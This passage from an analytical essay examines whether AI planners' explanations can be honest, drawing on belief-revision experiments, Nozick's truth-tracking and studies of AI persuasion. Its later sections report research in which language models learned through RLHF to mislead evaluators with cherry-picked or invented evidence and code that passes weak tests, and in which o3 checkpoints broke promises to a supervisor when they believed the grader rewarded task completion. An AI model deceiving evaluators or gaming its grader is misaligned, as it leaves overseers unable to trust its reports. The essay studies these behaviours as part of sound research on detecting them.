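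- In Type II, one of two rules fails. Loud music makes conversation difficult and makes the neighbors complain. The music was loud, but the neighbors didn't complain.
- In Type III, both rules fail. A struck match gives off light and smoke. Mary struck a match, and it gave off neither.

In the first experiment, 62 participants explained nine such conflicts in their own words, and the researchers worked out from each explanation which belief the participant had given up. In the second, 60 participants received explanations, for example that people who have taken fever medicine may not have a high temperature, and then said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. The third, with another 60 participants, replaced each general rule with particular cases. For example, four statements about whether orange juice and cola give energy to Tom and to Sarah replaced one rule about sugary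 drinks.

The researchers could classify just under 90 percent of the answers. Of those, they counted these shares as non-minimal:

| Problem type | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment | Average changes in the third | Changes needed in the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 82% | 79% | 72% | 2.14 | 1 |
| II | 87% | 91% | 65% | 2.87 | 1 |
| III | 81% | 86% | 64% | 3.81 | at most 2 |
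| All | 83% | 86% | 67% | | |

The first two columns are less striking than they look. Those experiments counted giving up a rule as non-minimal and giving up a fact as minimal, on the grounds that a rule carries more information. But dropping either the rule about fevers or the belief that Maria had one removes the contradiction with a single change, and Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that the classical theory treats the two as equally good. These figures mostly show that people would rather doubt a rule than a fact. The second experiment also pushed people toward doubting the rule, because every explanation it supplied was an exception to a rule. For example, hearing about fever medicine gives someone no reason to doubt that Maria had a fever.

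The third experiment is better evidence because it counts changes, but the explanations may account for many of them. Orange juice gave Tom no energy, and participants heard that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. If Tom has such a disorder, cola won't give him energy either, which makes two changes. If Jane's wooden match failed because it was wet, it wouldn't have given Peter light or smoke, which makes four. Applying the explanation to the cases it most obviously covers takes about two changes in the first two types and four in the third, which is close to the averages in the table. This is a guess about what participants did, since very different sets of answers can produce the same average. The experiment also counts altering a statement the same as discarding it. A participant who adds "unless they have a metabolic disorder" to all four statements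 about drinks has made four changes without losing anything true.

So the extra changes may be sensible, but they are still a problem for H + E because people apply an explanation to cases that nobody mentioned.

Vasileiou and Yeoh reported two experiments in the 2024 paper that introduced the explanation-guided operator. The first has the same number of participants and counts as the first experiment above, so it adds no independent evidence. In the second, 60 people received explanations for problems of Types II and III, and 92 percent of the 313 classified revisions were non-minimal by the same rule. Participants made 1.88 changes on average. The averages for each type differ between the paper's text and its table, and the two figures for Type III are 1.82 and 2.06. Anyone who accepts that Mary struck the match has to change both rules, so about two changes is no more than necessary.

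### Changes that nobody asked for

*Domino effects in causal contradictions* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2015) provides clearer evidence that people drop beliefs that haven't been contradicted. Participants read that David put a book on a shelf, the shelf collapsed and a vase broke. They then learned that David hadn't put the book there. The shelf could still have collapsed for another reason.

In an experiment with 20 people, only 15 percent still believed in the second event in a chain of three related events after learning that the first hadn't happened, and 20 percent still believed in the third. When the three events were unrelated, such as a creak in a closet, a dripping faucet and a lawn sprinkler, 95 percent still believed in each of the other two. The effect was mostly on later events. After learning that the last event in a chain hadn't happened, 90 percent still believed in the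 first. Two more experiments, with 32 and 24 people, found the same pattern. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The domino effect is compatible with the AGM postulates, which don't limit what else a person may give up when new information contradicts their beliefs. Someone who hears that north is blocked could discard everything they believed, keep only that sentence and its consequences, and still satisfy every postulate, including the supplementary ones. (This corresponds to ranking the world they first believed in as the most plausible and all the others as equally plausible below it.) The effect does count against the narrower assumption behind edit counting, that a world is less plausible the more of the person's earlier beliefs it contradicts. Participants seem to have cared more about whether the events made causal sense together.

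People also add beliefs that an explanation doesn't state. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues trained a program on answers from 38 users about a warehouse robot. The program predicted that users would accept a detour to an inspection station after hearing only that fragile boxes need inspection there, presumably because they would infer that this box was fragile. *Learning from explanations* describes a similar effect. People who know how the causes in a situation combine can infer from an explanation whether the cause it cites was normal or unusual.

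The warehouse users guessed correctly, which made the explanation shorter with no drawback. In version A of the building example, a guess could be wrong. Suppose the person hears that north and middle are blocked, remembers that both routes lie behind the left door, and concludes that the ceiling there has come down and jammed the door. They have lost a true belief by reasoning from two true statements. The robot's honest explanation has caused the same false belief as the lie about the door, and it is one sentence longer. When the person later needs the medical kit from the storeroom, they will have the outside wall cut open at a cost of 8, as they would after the lie.

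Wrong guesses can cancel the progress that true edits make, and they cause even more trouble for monotonic explanations. A person who hears about several blockages may give up a general rule, such as that corridors on the floor plan are open, and then have no reason to think the robot can get through to the south. The three-edit explanation may make this worse than the two-edit one, because it lists three of the four routes as blocked. Monotonicity covers every listener whose model lies between H and R, but both models contain an open south route, so a listener who doubts that route is open falls outside the range.

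Model reconciliation doesn't allow the obvious remedy, which is for the robot to add that the south route is open. An edit has to remove a difference between the two models, and H already contains this fact. The agent therefore can't confirm a belief the person already holds, even when its own corrections have made the person doubt it.

Framing loss has the same problem, since it measures how much worse off the listener is for deciding with H + E. If the listener revises their beliefs differently than the model assumes, an agent that chooses its statements for the listener's sake would calculate the loss from the wrong decision. Checking that each statement is true of R is unaffected, because it doesn't require predicting anything about the listener. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) avoids modeling the recipient, arguing that such a model would be an "unverifiable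 estimate". Its system instead reconciles reports about the state of the task and records where each came from. That is a reasonable choice for a handover, but a system without H can't check whether an explanation is complete or monotonic.

### Accepting, refusing and failing to notice

None of the experiments by Vasileiou and colleagues tested whether people would refuse an explanation. In the first, the instructions told participants that they knew the new information "for a fact". In the second, they heard that the explanation came from a trustworthy source. A few people in the first experiment denied the information anyway, but the researchers left such answers out of both categories. The results therefore can't show whether the Success postulate describes how people revise their beliefs.

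Baker, Denny and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning*, tested Success along with the other seven AGM postulates. They gave 30 people questions as everyday stories and in abstract form, with letters in place of sentences. For Success, 90 percent of answers to the stories and 77 percent of answers to the abstract questions agreed with the postulate. Closure and Vacuity also reached the researchers' threshold of 50 percent in both forms, though they admitted the threshold was arbitrary. Three others did badly, and two gave conflicting results. Inclusion, one of those two, forbids conclusions beyond what the old beliefs and the new information jointly imply. Only 23 percent of answers to the stories agreed with it, compared with 60 percent in the abstract form.

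*An Empirical Investigation for Patterns of Belief Change in Human Reasoning* (Baker, 2022) found a better fit. It split each postulate into a premise and a conclusion and asked people to rate how plausible each was on its own, and their ratings tended to agree with the postulates. This task is easier than deciding which of one's own beliefs to give up, so the two results may not conflict.

High agreement with Success challenges the view that an honest explanation must leave room for refusal, because a right to refuse protects few people if nearly everyone accepts what they hear. But participants reading a story have no stake in the answer. A commander who has just seen a crew walk through the north corridor might reject an explanation that contradicts this.

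People may also fail to notice inconsistencies they could object to. *Latest results* (Byrne, 2012) summarizes five studies by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, in which people who had explained an inconsistency were afterwards worse at detecting inconsistencies. Once they had found an exception to a rule, they treated the rule as holding only by default, so they no longer saw a conflict with it as an inconsistency. In Bascandziev's *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, 575 participants produced beliefs that contradicted each other but didn't spontaneously revise them.

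Dave can catch the robot breaking the promise behind monotonic explanations only if he notices a conflict. If the earlier explanation satisfied him, he may see the collapsed wall without connecting it to the route. He then still agrees, as the definition requires, but only because he hasn't thought about what he saw.

### Can people tell which plan is best?

Even someone who updates their model of the task exactly as the robot's explanation specifies has to work out that the robot's plan is now the best one. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a mock search-and-rescue task. As far as they knew, it was the first evaluation of model-reconciliation explanations with people.

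In the first part, students played the robot. Each saw twelve maps, each with a plan and a teammate's faulty copy of the map, and marked changes on the copy to convince the teammate that the plan would work and was the best available. Twelve students with no other instructions mostly marked every difference. The researchers asked another ten to use as little information as possible, and most of these gave minimal explanations. People therefore seem to keep explanations brief when asked rather than by default, at least when the maps are small and nobody is in a hurry.

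The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people would naturally explain a plan this way, because the researchers had shown participants how to mark up a map. Many added written comments. Some compared the cost of the plan with that of a particular alternative, which a list of edits doesn't do. Participants were also more certain that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient.

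In the second part, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. A large majority of those who asked judged the route correctly, whether they saw a minimal explanation or every difference. They also did well with a third kind of explanation, which on some maps showed only that the route would work. On those maps, most people correctly answered "workable".

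This is the best evidence for the method, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* still cites such studies as a sign that it is natural and effective. But the game showed H + E on the screen, so participants could find a route on the corrected map without having to remember the corrections and fit them into their own picture of a building. The researchers didn't ask what else participants had come to believe about the place, and they left monotonic explanations for later work.

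About a third of the time, people asked for an explanation even when the route was the best one on their own map. Under the formal definition, such a plan needs no explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues take this as a sign that people are not optimal planners, though they also attribute it to the scoring. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation deducted 5. Asking was worthwhile whenever an explanation would raise the chance of being right by more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points. Participants also believed they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible route, so even someone fairly sure of the answer could sensibly have asked.

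A commander can easily compare four routes with known costs, but may overlook the best route on a large map. A complete explanation can then fail to convince them, and an incomplete one can satisfy them because they haven't noticed the better route it fails to rule out. Machines can't always find the best plan either. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* deals with tasks that combine discrete choices with continuously changing quantities, such as a battery's charge. No procedure can find optimal plans for every such task (the problem is undecidable), and the work questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all.

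### Measuring the edit a person makes

To find out how far H + E is from the truth, researchers would have to ask people about the whole task before and after an explanation, including the parts that nobody mentioned. Let H₀ and H₁ be what a person really believes at those two times. The edit they have made is the difference between H₀ and H₁, and the models are right about this person if

H₁ = H₀ + E

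A comparison group should see the robot's route without hearing an explanation, because people also learn from the robot's behavior. Some of the students who played the robot left out facts that a teammate could infer from watching the plan succeed. If a teammate sees the robot come through a corridor that was supposed to be full of rubble, the robot doesn't need to explain that the corridor is clear.

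*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes an experiment of roughly this kind. Participants received song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct they were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. The researchers then measured how well participants understood why the system had picked the songs. Explanations that were correct and covered every cause produced the best understanding, but took more effort. Correct explanations that left out causes, as minimal explanations do by design, were the least popular and led to the most requests for clarification. Coverage improved understanding more than correctness did, although complete explanations that contained errors reduced trust.

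A study of plans could also separate two mistakes that the 2018 experiment couldn't. If a person rejects the robot's route although it is the best one in H₁, they have planned badly. If the route is the best in H + E but not in H₁, they have revised their beliefs in a way the robot didn't predict. To test monotonicity, the researchers could reveal the remaining facts one at a time, in different orders, and ask after each whether the person still agrees. To test refusal, they would need to give participants explanations from a source that nobody has vouched for, including some that contradict what the participants have seen.

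Asking people what they believe may make them think of things they would otherwise have missed, so it would help to also watch what they do. Experimenters could give some participants a second task, fetching the medical kit from the storeroom, after they hear only that north and middle are blocked. Participants who send someone through the left door have kept a belief that the robot never mentioned, while those who order the wall cut open have probably lost it.

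## Whether honest and manipulative explanation can be told apart

A second task like this can show what an explanation did to someone's beliefs, but not whether the robot was honest, because an honest explanation and a manipulative one can leave people with exactly the same beliefs.

Four of the tests described so far give a definite result for every explanation in the building example: whether each statement is true of R, whether the person would still agree after learning the rest of the truth, how many of the five facts the person has wrong, and the framing loss. The table shows the results for five cases, assuming that the person ends up with H + E.

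| Case | True of R? | Agreement survives? | Facts wrong, before and after | Framing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, all four differences | yes | yes | 4/5, then 0/5 | 0 |
| Version A, three-edit explanation | yes | yes | 4/5, then 1/5 | 0 |
| Version A, "north and middle are blocked" | yes | no | 4/5, then 2/5 | 0 |
| Version A, "the left door is blocked" | no | no | 4/5, then 5/5 | 0 |
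| Version B, "north and middle are blocked" | yes | no | 3/5, then 1/5 | 1 |

Most people would accept the first three explanations and object to the other two, but no single column gives that result.

Combining two columns works better. If an explanation must be true of R and have no framing loss, the first three cases pass and the other two fail. But somebody has to know whether the east route is clear to work out the framing loss, and a person who knew that wouldn't need the robot to explain its route.

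### The same sentence in two buildings

The two-edit message is identical in both versions, so no test that uses only the message and the person's beliefs can tell them apart. Checking the statements against the building itself wouldn't help either, because both are true in both versions.

If the robot has promised to give only monotonic explanations, the person learns more from the same sentence, but they have to trust the promise.

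The versions do differ in what lies beyond the collapsed wall. The robots may also differ in what they would have done if south had been a bad choice. One robot tells people that north and middle are blocked, and its reason for saying so is that south really is best. If south had been a bad choice, it would have gone another way. Another robot would still have gone south and said the same thing.

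### Would the person have agreed anyway?

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an extract from a book of 1981, uses this sort of "would have" to say what knowledge requires beyond true belief. A person knows p if four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. The person believes p.
3. If p were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If p were true, the person would believe it.

Nozick's last condition requires that the person would believe p not only in the actual situation but also in slightly different ones where p is still true. He says that a belief meeting conditions 3 and 4 *tracks* the truth.

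Nozick's example for condition 4 applies well to an agent that edits beliefs. A person has been floating in a tank all their life while psychologists stimulate their brain, and one day the psychologists make the person believe that he or she is floating in a tank. The belief is true, and the person wouldn't have it if they weren't in the tank. But the psychologists could just as easily have given the person any other belief, including that they weren't in a tank, so Nozick denies that the person knows they are in one.

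Condition 3 has a longer history. In their introduction to a collection of essays on it, Becker and Black trace the idea to Fred Dretske in 1971 and Alvin Goldman in 1976. They describe it as a capacity to distinguish the situation where p is true from situations where it isn't. It has well-known counterexamples as a definition of knowledge, but it can still serve as a test of an explainer. The test only requires asking whether the explainer would have persuaded the person to agree if the plan had not been optimal.

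In version A, south would become a bad choice if just one of these were clear: the north route, the middle route, or the way east beyond the collapsed wall. (Changing only the door or the wall would leave south the best choice.) The table shows whether the person would end up agreeing to the southern route in each of these buildings, with three different robots.

| Change to version A | Robot that takes the best route | Robot that always wants south but says only true things | Robot that always wants south and may lie |
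|---|---|---|---|
| North is clear | no | no | yes |
| Middle is clear | no | no | yes |
| East is clear (version B) | no | yes | yes |

The first robot never asks the person to agree to a bad route, because it takes a different one. The robot that says only true things can't justify the bad route if north or middle is clear, since it can't deny what the person already believes about the clear route. A robot that may lie can always blame the door.

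In version A, all three robots can give the same explanation, and the person will be right to agree that south is best. But only the belief from the first robot meets condition 3.

Condition 4 again requires that agreement survive learning further truths. Nozick borrows a case from Gilbert Harman in which newspapers report that a dictator has died and later print false denials. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick says this person doesn't know that the dictator is dead, because they would have believed the denials if they had seen them, like everyone else. Someone who hears the two-edit explanation in version A is in a similar position, even if the robot is honest, because they would stop agreeing if they heard the news about the wall, which, unlike the denials, is true.

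### How much agreement is worth

It would be harsh to treat a robot that wins agreement in one of three bad buildings the same as one that wins it in all three. Probabilities allow for degrees. According to Arló-Costa, Sherrilyn Roush's book *Tracking Truth* replaces Nozick's "would have" with conditional probabilities. Barnes (2006), commenting on the same book, explains how this also measures evidence. Evidence e supports a hypothesis h to the degree that e is likelier if h is true than if it is false:

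likelihood ratio = P(e | h) / P(e | not h)

Here h is "the plan is optimal" and e is "the person came to agree with it". Suppose that 60 percent of the robot's plans are optimal. One explainer wins agreement for 95 percent of the good plans and 10 percent of the bad ones, which is a ratio of 9.5. After the person agrees, the probability that the plan is optimal is

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.57 / 0.61 ≈ 0.93

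Another explainer wins 95 percent of both. Its ratio is 1, and the probability is

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.6

which is where it started. The person's agreement is worth nothing as evidence, although this explainer is the more persuasive of the two and does equally well on good plans. Anyone who studied only its good plans would think it excellent.

The same calculation also measures how much the rule against false statements helps. Suppose the good cases are all like version A, the bad ones are split equally among the three altered buildings, and every robot succeeds in version A. With the robot that may lie, agreement leaves the probability of a good case at 0.6. With the robot that wants south but says only true things, agreement raises it to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × ⅓), or about 0.82. The rule therefore helps a good deal, even though the robot can get around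 it in version B.

An auditor needs only a few cases to tell extreme explainers apart. Suppose the auditor sets up three buildings in which the robot's preferred plan is bad. An explainer that wins agreement to bad plans 10 percent of the time will win it in all three buildings once in a thousand attempts, while one that wins it 95 percent of the time will do so in 86 percent of attempts. If the robot drops the bad plan on its own, that counts as not winning agreement.

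### Whether listeners notice

People may be able to tell the difference without an audit. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5. After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. Some also saw a reason for the verdict, written by GPT-3.

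A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may simply be because the ratings had more room to change, since someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation confirms it.

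People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking had no clear protection. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation. Participants were less convinced by false headlines when the reason didn't logically support the verdict. That is useful against clumsy deception, but "north and middle are blocked" is a perfectly good reason for not going north. (Labeling explanations is hard for researchers too. One of the study's printed examples of a deceptive explanation is that a plane's black box is painted bright orange, which is true.)

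*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the two success rates. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions, with a reward for right answers. Some chatted about each question with a partner, either a person paid to persuade them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the experimenters randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

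Claude won agreement 88.6 percent of the time when arguing for the right answer and 45.7 percent when arguing for the wrong one. With a prior of 0.6, agreement therefore raises the probability that its answer is right to 0.74. This sounds like modest progress until one compares it with silence. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2 percent of the time, so they would have "agreed" with a silent partner on 70.2 percent of its right answers and 29.8 percent of its wrong ones. That would raise 0.6 to 0.78. Claude's arguments made agreement more common and slightly less informative. (For the human persuaders, who won 85.1 and 35.4 percent, the figure is also 0.78.)

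Quiz takers did learn something as they went. Their agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their agreement with its right answers didn't fall significantly. People who stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one agreed with Claude less afterwards, 60.5 percent of the time compared with 72.6 percent. They could learn this way because they sometimes knew the answer, whereas the person outside the damaged building rarely finds out which routes were open.

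### Persuading with information

More recent experiments have used longer conversations with AI systems. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 after arguments for the theory and fell by 12.1 after arguments against. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. A fact-check rated about 91 percent of the theories false, so the chatbot was usually right when it argued against one, but this gave it no clear advantage on average. Arguments against a theory did produce more of the very large changes in belief.

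Participants in that experiment rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative, and thought the two chatbots about equally unbiased. (The paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments gives the higher ratings to the chatbot arguing against the theories, so this finding is less secure than the changes in belief.)

Costello and colleagues then tried something close to the rule that every statement must be true by telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. A fact-check rated 5.9 percent of its claims in support of the theories as clearly false, down from 22.8 percent, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it after setting out the facts.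 In conversations where it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent as large as before.

The rule thus helps a lot but doesn't solve the whole problem, as in the building example. The remaining effect seems to come from true statements that the chatbot selected or stripped of context. Even without the rule, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by more than 10 points. The damage was reversible in the first experiment, where participants believed the theory less than they had at the start after a second chatbot corrected the false claims. But such a correction requires someone to know which claims were false, and there is nothing to correct when all of them are true.

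To find what makes such conversations persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were more persuasive than those told to use stories or appeal to people's moral values, and 27 percent more persuasive than those told only to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75 percent for models that had only their developers' own training.

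In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes this as good news, because if chatbots persuade by giving evidence, they rely on the same human reasoning as a good book does, and people will stop trusting those that prove unreliable. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did begin to withdraw their trust.

However, the amount of information in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is right. Hackenburg and colleagues' models argued for whichever side they were assigned and could produce plenty of claims to support it. Accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since conversations with more of them were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims.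 Telling a model to make things up didn't increase persuasion either, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stafford compares the pattern to bullshit in the philosophical sense, where the speaker chooses words for how they sound and doesn't care whether they are true.

These chatbots do almost the opposite of a robot that gives minimal explanations, because they get people to agree by adding more. Asking for longer explanations therefore doesn't protect people unless somebody also checks what is missing.

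### Deception that nobody programmed

In all these experiments, somebody told the AI system which side to argue for. This fits Chakraborti and Kambhampati's view that, except for omissions, an AI system deceives only if someone programs it to.

They are right about a planner that searches only through edits taken from R. But most current AI systems get much of their behavior from training, in which they try things and learn to do more of what scores well. If the score depends on people's approval, a system can learn to mislead them without anyone intending it.

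Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training one model to predict which answers people will approve of, then adjusting another model to give answers that the first scores highly. Wen and colleagues did this with a small language model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

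After training, evaluators approved more answers, but the model was hardly more accurate. In one setup, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. This share is the success rate on bad cases required for the counterfactual test. If evaluators accepted 95 percent of right answers both times (an illustrative figure), their approval would have raised the probability that an answer was right from 0.6 to 0.78 before training, but only to 0.69 afterwards.

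The model had learned to cherry-pick evidence or invent it. In a programming task, another model learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. Both models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators were in a hurry. But Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods and never asked the models to deceive anyone.

A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score will behave identically whenever the score rewards the intended behavior. A later paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), separates them by changing what the model believes about its *grader*, the automatic process that scores it. The researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's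 leadership wants honesty, and the other learns the reverse. The researchers then compare how the copies behave.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its work without the tool. The test was run on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capability training that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap also grew during training in a test about falsifying reports.

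These versions of o3 lacked the safety training given to released models, and the invented documents may have prompted more reasoning about honesty than usual. The evidence for a growing preference for the grader was mixed on more routine coding tasks. The experiments therefore show what training can produce, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is in the systems people use.

They still undermine the claim that deception needs a programmer. Completeness measures approval. If developers trained a robot to explain its plans and scored it on whether people agreed, it would get the same reward in version B as in version A. If it could lie, it would also get that reward for the false statement about the door, and possibly a bonus because the statement is short.

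### Who could run the tests

An inspector can catch bad arguments from the message alone, and people do notice some of them. Checking the message's statements against R also requires the agent's model, and checking that agreement would survive requires H as well.

Access to R is realistic for a planner, whose model is a file that people can read. A language model has no such file, but researchers can try to read its internal activity instead. Wen and colleagues found that one method of doing this detected deliberately planted flaws in one model's programs almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through training.

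Measuring either distance from the truth or framing loss requires access to the world, and measuring framing loss also requires knowing the person's own costs. That access often comes late. Once crews have cleared the building, somebody can work out how much worse off yesterday's explanation left the commander. This doesn't help the commander today, but it does add to the robot's record.

The counterfactual test needs that record, or a set of staged cases in which the auditor knows the best plan. It doesn't require anyone to read R, but an agent may recognize that a case is staged. When Højmark and colleagues told models what a grader wanted, some treated the information as a trap. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training instead, which an outside auditor usually can't do.

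An inspector can test the robot in the building more easily by taking version A, changing fact 5 in R so that the east route is clear, and running the planner again. An honest robot will now go east. If the designers have hidden their private reasons in a cost of 4.5 for south, the robot will still go south and still say that north and middle are blocked. The inspector will then know that something is wrong without finding the 4.5.
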